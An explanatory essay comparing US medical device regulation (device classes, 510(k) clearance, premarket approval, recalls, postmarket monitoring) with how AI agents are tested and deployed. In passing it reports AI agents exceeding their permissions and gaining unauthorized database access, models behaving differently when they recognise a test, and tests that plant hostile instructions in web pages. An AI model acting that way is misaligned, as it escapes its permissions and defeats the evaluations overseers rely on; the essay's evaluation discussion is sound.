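# When passing evaluations should not be enough to deploy an AI agent

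## How medical devices reach the market, and how AI agents are deployed

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions through tools or accounts, whereas a chatbot only answers. It might edit the code of a live website or pay a supplier's invoice. Deploying an agent means letting it act for real users or on real systems. Before that, its developer normally runs evaluations, which are tests under set conditions, each with a score or a pass mark. When an agent has met every pass mark, somebody must still decide whether it may start work, with which accounts and under how much supervision. People disagree about how far the test results should settle that decision, because test conditions never exactly match real use.

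Regulators of medical devices have worked on a version of this problem for fifty years. A pacemaker also passes tests in its maker's hands before it is used in hospitals that the maker does not control, and the United States has kept a long public record of what happened afterwards. The agency in charge, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), put the number of devices it regulates at 264,670 in its report for 2025.

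### The 1976 law and its classes of device

Federal law had long required approval for new drugs, but until 1976 it left new devices mostly to the states. The US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) recounts how that changed. Complex devices multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, and some failed. The most notorious was the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive introduced in 1970 that was linked to serious infections and several deaths. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and California passed a law requiring approval before sale. Congress then passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which displaced some state rules and sorted devices into three classes by risk.

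Class I includes elastic bandages and examination gloves, whose makers must follow "general controls" such as rules on labeling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet "special controls", such as performance standards or surveillance after sale. Class III includes replacement heart valves and pacemakers. A device generally belongs in Class III if lighter controls cannot give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and if it supports life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or carries a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. A device's class depends largely on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker states.

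According to the FDA, 47% of devices are in Class I, 43% in Class II and 10% in Class III. This split is rough, since the agency was already giving the Class I figure in 2008. The FDA also says that 95% of Class I devices are exempt from review before sale, so about 45% of all devices go on the market without the agency reviewing them first, although their makers still have to register and list them.

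### The routes to market

Makers of the remaining devices take one of three routes.

| Route | Which devices take it | What the maker must show | FDA authorizations in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Most of Class II, a little of Class I | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale | 3,238 |
| De Novo | New low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing suitable to compare them with | General controls, with special controls where needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 27 |
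| Premarket approval (PMA) | Most of Class III | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | 41 |

The counts come from Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy that searched the FDA's databases. They show that about 98% of the devices that took any of the three routes took 510(k). The proportion has barely changed in twenty years. For 2005, the Supreme Court cited 3,148 510(k) clearances and 32 premarket approvals. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found yearly averages of 2,825 and 31 between 2008 and 2017.

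Congress created the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, to treat competitors fairly. It had let devices that were on sale before the Amendments stay on the market until the FDA demanded proof for them. This would have given the older products a permanent advantage, so Congress also let in new devices that were substantially equivalent to them. The earlier device in the comparison is called the predicate. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* explains that a predicate can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, or one that the agency has since found equivalent to another, so comparisons can follow one another for decades. Dubin and colleagues note that the evidence is frequently bench testing and descriptive analysis. Only a small percentage of 510(k) submissions need clinical data.

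Premarket approval is much more demanding. The application typically fills several volumes and must include every study of the device's safety and effectiveness that the maker knows of or should know of, along with a full account of the components, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours. The FDA can consult a panel of outside experts or ask for more data. It weighs the probable benefit against the probable harm, so it can approve a dangerous device for patients who have no better option.

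A new kind of device with no predicate goes into Class III by default, even if its risk is modest. The maker can file a De Novo request to argue for a lower class, and if the FDA agrees, later products can use the device as their predicate.

FDA review takes months. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives an average of 139 days from submission to decision for 510(k)s filed in fiscal year 2024. The average was 302 days for premarket approval applications filed in 2023, a group that also includes major supplements to earlier approvals.

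### Clearance is not approval

People often say that a device is "FDA approved" when the FDA has only cleared it through 510(k) review. In *Riegel*, the US Supreme Court repeated its earlier description of that review as "focused on equivalence, not safety", and contrasted it with premarket approval, which it called federal safety review. Under the federal rule *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (FindLaw's copy), clearance "does not in any way denote official approval", and a maker who gives the impression that it does is misbranding the product.

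The FDA's advice to consumers is a little more generous, and explains "substantially equivalent" as "as safe and effective". Both descriptions can be right, because the FDA finds only that a cleared device is about as good as its predicate. In many cases, the agency never formally assessed how good the predicate was.

FDA approval also has limits, because the agency judges a device under the conditions of use on its label, and doctors do not always follow them. Charles Riegel's doctor, for example, put an approved balloon catheter into a heavily calcified artery, although the label warned against using it in such patients. The doctor then inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery.

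Approval also applies to a particular version of a device. A maker must get the FDA's permission, through a supplement to the original application, before changing an approved device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness. A significant change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k). Babic (2024), in *Comment on "The Regulation of Medical AI"*, described medical software under this regime as locked from the day of authorization. He thought this was a poor fit for programs whose main benefit comes from learning from new data. The FDA has since relaxed this restriction somewhat with the predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and their tests for the agency to authorize in advance.

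### Recalls

Once a device is on sale, its maker must report certain malfunctions and any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. Some of these reports lead to a recall. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as removing or correcting a device that violates FDA law. The device may be taken away from where people use or sell it, or the problem may be corrected there through a change such as a repair, a new label or a different setting. Doctors and patients often have to weigh the risk of surgery to remove a recalled implant against the risk of leaving it in.

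The FDA grades each recall by the harm it might involve:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause a temporary or reversible health problem, or there is a slight chance of serious harm.
- **Class III:** the product is unlikely to cause any health problem or injury.

Recalls are numbered in the opposite order from devices, so Class I covers the lowest-risk devices but the most serious recalls.

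Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, and the FDA has rarely ordered one. The number of recalls therefore partly reflects how diligently companies look for faults and admit them. Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser interviewed in *Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products are 'warning shot'* (Schmitt, 2023), argued that companies correct products all the time and that only Class I recalls should cause real concern.

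### What an agent consists of, and how developers test it

An AI agent is built around a model, a trained neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model can act only through software that developers build around it. This software gives the model a task, checks its output for requests to use a tool, carries them out and returns the results, repeating the cycle until the task is finished or something stops it. The tools may include a web browser, a database or a payment system. Many agents also have a memory that persists between steps. Permissions determine which accounts the agent can reach and which actions it can take without a person's approval.

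*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a hospital example to draw the same distinction between a model and an agent. A model may interpret a scan and write a report. An agent may also run a separate program that outlines a tumor, fetch the patient's records and the clinical guidelines, and combine all of this information. An agent's permissions matter as much as its model. The same model can power an agent that drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign or one that sends the prescription to the pharmacy.

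Agent evaluations fall roughly into two groups. Capability tests measure whether the agent can do the work. The tester sets it a batch of tasks, usually in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of a computer system), and counts how many it completes. Safety tests check whether the agent does harmful things. A tester may ask for help with a crime, or hide a hostile instruction in a web page to see whether the agent obeys it. Other safety tests check whether the agent stays within its permissions when exceeding them would finish the job faster. Developers usually choose the tests and set the pass marks themselves, sometimes with outside evaluators.

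Such tests vary widely in how closely they resemble real use. In medicine, Fan and colleagues provisionally included 557 studies of agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert panels. Most studies reported accuracy or a similar score on the task. They were less consistent in checking whether the agent picked the right tool, recovered from its errors or left a record that a clinician could follow.

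Several parties usually share the decision to deploy an AI agent. A developer releases a model, another company may build the agent around it and choose the tools, and a customer then connects its own accounts and sets the permissions. Each can have good evidence about its own part while nobody has tested the assembled system. By contrast, an applicant for premarket approval of a medical device has to account for the whole device in one application.

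### Which deployment decisions the law governs

As of late 2026, no general US law requires developers to get a regulator's permission before deploying an agent. Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework as of September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill that has been before Congress since July, would introduce independent audits and a single national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

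California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose ones. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, and Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that they have further duties "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The Illinois law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the same deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists what developers will have to publish by the time they deploy a model, including its intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can publish this information on the day of release, so nobody outside the company needs to have read it beforehand.

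*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that moves faster than detailed rules can. Illinois goes furthest and, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act but does not certify that a given agent is fit for a given job.

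These statutes bind developers of frontier models, not the wholesaler that gives an agent its purchasing account. The wholesaler decides whether to do that, within whatever terms the developer sets, and contract and negligence law apply afterwards if something goes wrong. But an agent that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device and need the FDA's authorization, although Babic notes that the agency often chooses not to enforce its rules on "health or wellness" software. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes a law that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans some practices.

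### How devices and agents are alike, and how they differ

In both fields the maker does most of the testing. FDA reviewers mainly read what the company sends them, and an AI developer's published results are its own account of its product. People also use both kinds of product in ways the tests didn't cover. Riegel's doctor exceeded the device's rated pressure, and a customer can give an agent a task or an account that no evaluation included. Singer and colleagues report that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. Both kinds of product also change often after release. In 2025 the FDA granted 41 new premarket approvals and authorized 2,210 supplements to existing ones, and AI developers often replace a model within months.

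The first difference is purpose. A medical device has a stated intended use, and its class, tests and label all depend on it. A general-purpose agent may do bookkeeping and rewrite a database on the same day, and its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will ask it to do.

Software is also far easier to change or withdraw than a physical device. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can alter it or switch it off within hours, whereas the maker of a faulty hip implant has to reach patients through their surgeons. The developer can no longer do this once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves, and switching an agent off does not reverse a payment it has already sent.

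The last difference is that a model, unlike a balloon catheter, may recognize from the wording of a task or an unusually tidy sandbox that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model may then behave differently than it would in ordinary work.

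## The case for treating a passed evaluation as enough

The simplest view of deployment is that an agent that meets a published pass mark may start work without further permission. Hardly anyone defends this for every product, but several officials, companies and policy institutes defend something close to it for particular products, usually because they object to the requirements others want to add to the test.

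The most prominent is David Sacks, who helps lead President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies in September that they were free to slow down on their own, but should stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. In an interview with CBS News that month, published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the wider alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic." Sacks argues against approval and in favor of lawsuits and market pressure, and does not name a test that would be good enough.

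The largest AI developers mostly oppose treating a passed evaluation as enough. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on November 30 for limits on AI. The clearest support for relying on tests comes from medicine, including from the FDA.

### One published test for everyone

The FDA already clears a few types of medical device on roughly these terms. Its Safety and Performance Based Pathway covers ten well-understood types, including surgical sutures, Foley catheters and daily-wear soft contact lenses. A maker can show that its product meets the FDA's published performance criteria instead of testing it side by side with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The maker must still name a predicate with the same indications for use, and the agency can still ask for more information.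 The FDA reasons that a new device can count as equally safe and effective if it reaches the same performance levels as one already on the market.

Companies like a passed evaluation to be enough because they then know the target before they spend money to reach it. Two companies with the same results should get the same decision, and an outsider can repeat the test. The device makers' association AdvaMed (2025) asked the White House for this sort of consistency across the agencies that oversee medical AI.

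Other requirements leave more to an official's judgment, such as whether a company's risk assessment is thorough enough, and large companies can afford the staff to argue about it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for legislation in November 2026, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that suit them. According to VandeHei and Allen, he described the plan's requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October he was less absolute about a bill that he said Anthropic wrote, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be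 reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Medical device regulation offers some evidence that review favors incumbents. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that it did not move. After a move from Class III to Class II, which usually replaced premarket approval with 510(k) clearance, submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least FDA experience and by about 50% among those with the most. The number of newcomers rose by 600%, although from a base of only one new firm per device type every ten years. Inexperience with the agency had apparently been a barrier in itself. The AI Now Institute, in a memo on an "FDA for AI", treats approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point of intervention, but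 concedes that the FDA's reliance on industry fees gives companies leverage over the agency.

A published test still leaves discretion to whoever chooses it, though. The FDA invites industry to propose criteria for further device types, which established companies are well placed to do. Equal treatment is also worth little if the test measures the wrong thing. A suture's strength on a test bench probably predicts its strength in a wound fairly well. The argument applies to agents only where the test tasks resemble the agents' work in the same way.

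### Delay has victims

In *Healthcare AI Regulation*, Kev Coleman (2024), a fellow at the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, argues that delaying better AI products injures patients, as faulty products do. He accepts the FDA's existing routes for software and objects mainly to broad new rules on top of them. Within those routes, he would let a system work without a clinician's help if the data show that it works that way. He also thinks that a system nobody can fully explain may still be safe, provided its benefits have been demonstrated.

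The case for skipping a field trial depends partly on how much harm a bad agent could do before anyone stopped it. Suppose a new agent would prevent ten serious medication errors a month, and a trial would delay its use by six months. If the agent works, the delay allows sixty errors that it would have prevented. Suppose also that one in ten such agents is bad and that the trial would catch every bad one. The expected number of errors due to the delay is then 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the trial is worthwhile only if a bad agent would cause more than 540 errors before being stopped. A hospital that would notice the trouble within a week should probably skip the trial, but it should run one if the agent could corrupt every patient's record overnight.

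The case against delay is strong when harm is limited or reversible, but it weakens quickly when harm is neither. It also depends on the product usually being good, which the trial was partly meant to test.

The delays are real. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young device companies, which put the average cost of the 510(k) route at $24 million and the delay at ten months. Premarket approval cost an average of $75 million. Harrison.ai, which makes software that reads medical scans, has needed eight FDA clearances to cover twelve uses in chest X-rays and brain scans. According to Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that makers often sell a reduced version of their software in the United States. This evidence makes it plausible that patients lose out, but it doesn't show how many do, or how badly.

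### Small improvements should not need a full trial

Harrison.ai's October 2025 announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, proposed that a company with one relevant 510(k) clearance could add capabilities to a product line without filing for a separate FDA review of each. In return, the company would monitor the software in use, be more open about it and train the people who use it. The petition therefore did not treat a pass as enough on its own.

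The FDA already exempts some Class II devices from 510(k) review. Its notice on the petition, *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), lists four things it generally considers:

- The device type has no significant history of false claims or of risks built into it.
- People already understand which features make it safe and effective.
- Users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would not materially raise the risk.
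- Changes are unlikely to put the device in a different class.

On April 1, 2026, the FDA turned Harrison.ai down. Carey summarizes the decision in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency did not accept that one clearance shows a company will test its next product properly. It had reviewed every device cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put every application on hold at some stage, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had an authorization for similar software. The agency also did not accept that radiologists would readily notice errors. When software flags a spot on a mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell whether the flag is correct without a biopsy.

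The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also objected to the exemption because it would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, opposed the petition too, arguing that the existing system of testing products before sale works. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the coalition as saying that the present framework "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms".

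The dispute was therefore about skipping the test for the next version. An agent's developer has less reason to ask for that, because rerunning an automated evaluation is usually cheap compared with a new study in patients. The sensible form of the argument is that a small change should require only the same test again. This argument assumes that the agent in use is the version that passed, and that the old test would reveal whatever the change has broken.

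### Most cleared devices never face a recall

Critics of the FDA often cite a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that companies had recalled more than one in ten of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. CEPR, a think tank that wants stricter rules, uses the figure in *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*. Yet few of these devices had needed clinical data, and almost nine in ten were never recalled. Stronger evidence also does not guarantee that a device will avoid recall. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the past decade had serious recalls, though those devices were more dangerous to begin with.

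Recall counts are weak evidence for this argument because they measure how often something went wrong, not how much harm it did. One failure in ten may be tolerable in an agent that formats spreadsheets but would be alarming in one that moves money.

Rogers has better evidence, from injuries after the FDA relaxed its requirements. When the agency moved device types from Class II to Class I, which largely ended review before sale, yearly hospitalizations linked to them fell by 61% to 71% relative to comparable types. Rogers attributes this mainly to liability. Companies that had met the Class II requirements could use this as a defense in court, and they lost that defense when the FDA removed the requirements. Safety improved most at large firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit. A later round of deregulation, in 2015, didn't change companies' liability and produced no detectable improvement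 in safety.

Sacks's complaint about approval that overrides liability has some basis. In *Riegel*, the burst catheter case, the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. Congress could write an approval regime for agents that does the same.

The study is less reassuring about riskier and newer products. Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious harm after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but the preferred estimate suggests a sizable rise in hospitalizations. The Brookings economist Matthew Fiedler, discussing an earlier version, called the safety results for these moves mixed and "somewhat noisy" (Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*). Rogers also estimates that lighter rules stopped making devices more dangerous only once a type had been around for about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class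 II to I). Those numbers shouldn't be applied directly to software, but they come from products such as contact lenses and ventilator tubing, whose ways of failing were familiar by then, and agents are much newer.

The argument about incumbents also partly conflicts with the argument about liability, because the small firms that gain the most from lighter review are also the least restrained by lawsuits. A firm with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying. Rogers suggests requiring such firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their products.

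### Agents for which a pass plausibly suffices

These arguments make a good case for treating a passed evaluation as enough if the agent's test resembles its use, the harm it can do is limited or reversible, and it stays the same after the test. Some agents plausibly meet all three conditions.

A passed evaluation can be enough for an agent that drafts routine letters for its user. A few hundred past requests make a realistic test, and a bad draft wastes only a few minutes, since nothing goes out until the user sends it. But the user must be able to recognize a bad draft. An office manager can usually do this with a letter to a supplier, but perhaps not with a contract, for much the same reason that a radiologist cannot check a flagged spot by looking at it. The FDA has become more willing to rely on the user. In January 2026 it began letting some software that gives doctors a single recommendation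 enter the market without review, according to a report from the news site STAT quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Opens Comment on Rubrum Petition to Exempt Much AI from Review* (2025, since updated).

A passed evaluation can also be enough for an agent that works on a copy of a system. For example, the agent might reorganize a duplicate of a company's customer database. If it makes a mess, someone can delete the duplicate and start again. The copy needs to be cut off from the internet, because deleting it would not undo a leak if the agent sent the customer list to a stranger. The pass covers only the work inside the copy, and putting the result into the live system is a separate decision with different risks.

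In both cases, the pass applies only to the combination of model, tools and permissions that was tested. If the developer replaces the model or the customer connects an email account, the agent has to be tested again.

An agent that pays invoices seems to fail these conditions. Fraudsters will send it invoices that no tester thought of, and money that has left the account may be impossible to recover. But the company can limit its losses by restricting the agent's permissions. If the agent can pay at most twenty invoices a day, of up to $50 each, it cannot lose more than $1,000 a day in payments. Passing the evaluation might then be enough for a company that checks its account every morning.

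Supporters of stricter rules accept part of this case. The AI Now Institute writes in its memo that FDA-style methods apply best to a specific application, where testers can check whether it is safe and does its job. For a general-purpose model, there may be too many possible harms to test for in advance.

### Better tests or more gates

Relying on a test need not mean neglecting safety, which is the obvious objection to it. Coleman calls patient safety an overarching concern of his paper, and he objects to late products because delay leads to injuries. Sacks wants developers to pay for the harm they cause. People who hold this view can consistently support much harder tests than those in use now, but they oppose a further stage after the test in which an applicant who has met every stated requirement can still be refused.

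Defenders of tests also have a reason to prefer improving the test. If an agent deletes a customer's files because of an ambiguous instruction, testers can add that situation to the evaluation, and every later agent has to handle it. An official who rejects one agent on a hunch protects the public only from that agent. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI describes a possible middle course, in which testers first benchmark the device and then confirm its performance clinically before it reaches patients. Defenders of tests would want to know what the clinical stage catches that the benchmark misses, and would try to add it to the benchmark.

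This works only after someone has seen the failure. Testers learned about the deleted files because a customer lost them, so even people who would rely on tests alone need reports about agents already in use.

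## The case for deploying earlier and monitoring afterwards

If some failures appear only in use, it may make sense to deploy sooner and monitor more closely. People who hold this view still want tests before deployment, but they think further testing soon stops being worth the delay, because the remaining failures are too rare or too slow to appear for any practical test to find them.

The chance of seeing a rare failure depends on how many tasks the agent performs. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one of every 10,000 tasks. There is about a 90% chance that an evaluation of 1,000 tasks will include no such mistake (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). If the agent then handles 200,000 tasks a day for real users, it will make about twenty of these mistakes on its first day.

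Slow failures appear because something changes after the test. A hospital may start treating older patients, or the company that supplies the underlying model may replace it. The FDA made a similar point in 2025, when it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. According to Law (2025), the agency said that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behavior in changing, real-world settings.

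### The trade the FDA is considering

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that use AI to produce text, images or other new content. The center says it is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks, and to rely more on monitoring after sale. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) singles out that sentence as the most important. These devices are difficult for the agency because they take open-ended questions and give varying answers. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

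The paper does not commit the FDA to anything. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. A formal policy could be months or years away, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington. The firm notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance took years more. The new paper has drawn more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

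The FDA is already trying something close to earlier deployment with monitoring afterwards in a pilot program called TEMPO. The pilot lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual requirement for authorization before sale. MedTech Dive gives the example of Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Three ways to monitor a device in use

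*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists three monitoring methods from the FDA's paper. An example, such as a program that chats with diabetes patients about their insulin doses, makes them easier to follow.

The maker reruns the pre-sale tests at intervals, with the same questions and pass marks. If the score drops, something in the product has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model without telling anyone. Innolitics proposed a nightly version to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024, in which an AI model would generate test cases suited to each hospital and software would compare the device's answers with the expected ones. Repeating tests is cheap, but it finds only the kinds of failure the tests already cover. If no original question involved a patient who types a dose in the wrong units,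 the program can mishandle such patients and still pass.

Independent clinicians can read a sample of real conversations and judge the advice. They can notice situations that no tester thought of, but they are much less likely to catch a rare mistake early, because they see only a fraction of the conversations. If they read a random 1%, about 100 harmful mistakes will happen on average before one turns up in the sample, however often the mistakes occur. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Software could check every conversation, although it might miss the same things as the device, especially if both run on the same model.

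**Watching for drift.** Drift is a gradual change in a product's performance, or in the conditions that affect it. The maker might track the patients' ages, the length of their questions and how often the program tells somebody to go to the hospital. If that rate doubles in January, the program may have become too cautious, or there may be more sick patients. The maker can't tell which from the statistics alone, so somebody still has to read the conversations.

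These methods work best together. Clinicians can use a drift alarm to choose which conversations to read, and the mistakes they find can become new test questions. None of these methods helps much with a mistake that is very rare and very harmful, unless the patient or a doctor notices it and complains.

### The arguments over the trade

Innolitics, which prepares FDA applications for makers of AI devices and so has a commercial interest, supports the trade without reservation. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of the product on one group of patients, months before launch, and that paying for the study before there is any revenue can bankrupt the manufacturer. Monitoring continues as the product changes, and the manufacturer can pay for it out of sales. The firm thinks the FDA would end up with more evidence than it gets now. Its point about a single version and a single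 group is a good one, but it is weaker as an argument for doing less testing before sale, since even a limited study can reveal a bad product before it reaches the market.

Coleman, the Paragon fellow who argues that delay injures patients, and Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, are more cautious in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025). They call review before sale "still necessary" and want to add monitoring only for devices whose outputs vary unpredictably and could do meaningful harm. For devices that adapt to new data, the maker's original tests would be repeated at increasingly long intervals while the results stay stable. Hospitals using the same device would pool their results so that any hospital with unusually bad ones would stand out. The scheme is voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join, partly for fear of lawsuits. They note that the FDA has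 acknowledged lacking the resources to expand such monitoring much by itself.

The FDA's past practice gives some reason to doubt that it will go through with the trade. Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency's guidance on weighing benefits and risks offered a similar one, allowing that data collected after sale might settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. In practice, Lenz writes, the device center has "been reluctant to adopt this trade-off". Lenz also sees a gap in the current quality rules. After release, a maker must verify a device again when its design changes, but a generative AI device may get worse without a design change.

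It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that responsibility should fall on the makers according to groups representing doctors and hospitals, who argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

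AdvaMed, the device makers' association, has resisted new monitoring duties that apply to every AI device. In comments quoted by MedTech Dive, it said that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm both safety and innovation, and asked the FDA to build on existing quality rules according to risk. That position is reasonable on its own, but it is hard to reconcile with a lighter review before sale, because the FDA would be lowering its standard and getting little in return if makers could decide for themselves how closely to monitor.

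### What happens after a device fails

The FDA already depends on monitoring after sale for every device, so its record gives some idea of what it would get from approving devices earlier and monitoring them afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined part of that record in *Medical Device Recalls* (December 2025). It counted 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers found the problem in 3,788 of them (96%). The FDA found it in 145, formally requested a recall in one, and ordered none. The FDA has been able to order recalls since 1990 and has done so four times, most recently in 1992.

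When a maker corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a health risk, it has ten working days to tell the FDA. Its recall plan covers whom it will notify and whether the public needs a warning. The FDA grades the recall by severity and can recommend changes to the plan, but officials told GAO that they cannot legally require the maker to adopt them. The maker then contacts its customers and repairs or collects the devices. During this work, the FDA should read the maker's progress reports and, for some recalls, check that hospitals received the notice and followed it. Once the maker considers its work finished, the FDA closes the recall if it decides that the maker has made all reasonable efforts.

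GAO found that staff shortages affect the later steps most. Officials said they often skip the progress reports and in-person checks to concentrate on the most serious recalls and on the early stages. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the maker finishing it, but 74% of the 1,408 recalls it had closed took longer. Class I recalls, the most serious kind, took an average of 632 business days to close, or about two and a half years. The agency was hiring three more recall staff when a federal hiring freeze stopped it in early 2025.

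These delays are less alarming than they look, because a maker may have repaired every device long before the FDA closes the file. But GAO measured them from the start of the recall, and patients are at risk from the moment the fault appears. Two of its examples show how long that risk can last. In 2023, an FDA inspector found that a company's warming blanket had overheated and burned patients, and that the company had broken the law by not reporting the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December. In the second example, a maker of breathing tubes received 77 complaints between March 2020 and May 2024, some of them about deaths. The FDA classified the recall as Class I in September 2022, but the maker did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024.

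These two examples show that a product can stay in use after a fault is found, even when the regulator knows about the fault. They are too few to establish a typical delay.

The FDA has started warning the public sooner about some device problems. It used to wait until it had graded a recall, which took an average of 32 business days for Class I recalls in 2024. In November 2024, it began a pilot of "early alerts" for potentially serious problems with some kinds of device. In one case that GAO describes, the alert came three business days after the recall began.

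### Why reports do not give a failure rate

FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review two to four million reports a year of harm and malfunction involving medical devices. Even so, many failures never reach them. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report problems, but individual doctors and patients can choose whether to. Someone must first suspect that the device, not the illness, caused the harm, which is especially hard with software. If a program misses a tumor, the patient goes home and nothing seems to have gone wrong. According to 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to update its reporting system to catch problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

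A report may also stay out of public view. Coleman and Pencina cite the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting program, which hid many harmful events from the public until 2019, and say it left doctors and hospitals uneasy.

Even with complete reports, calculating how often a device fails requires a count of uses. If hospitals report 50 injuries from a device, the reported rate is 1 in 100 if they have used it 5,000 times, but 1 in 20,000 if they have used it a million times. If only one injury in ten gets reported, the true rate is ten times higher in both cases. GAO mentions more than 500 reports of deaths associated with a recalled breathing machine since 2021. That number justifies an investigation, but working out how dangerous the machine is to a patient also requires the number of users and an estimate of how many would have died anyway.

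### Monitoring an agent

Some of these obstacles don't apply to agents. The software around an agent can log every task, tool call and reply, so counting uses takes little extra work. Investigators can also see exactly what the agent did before a failure, whereas a surgeon may have to reconstruct an operation from memory. Developers can also withdraw an agent faster, at least when they run it on their own servers.

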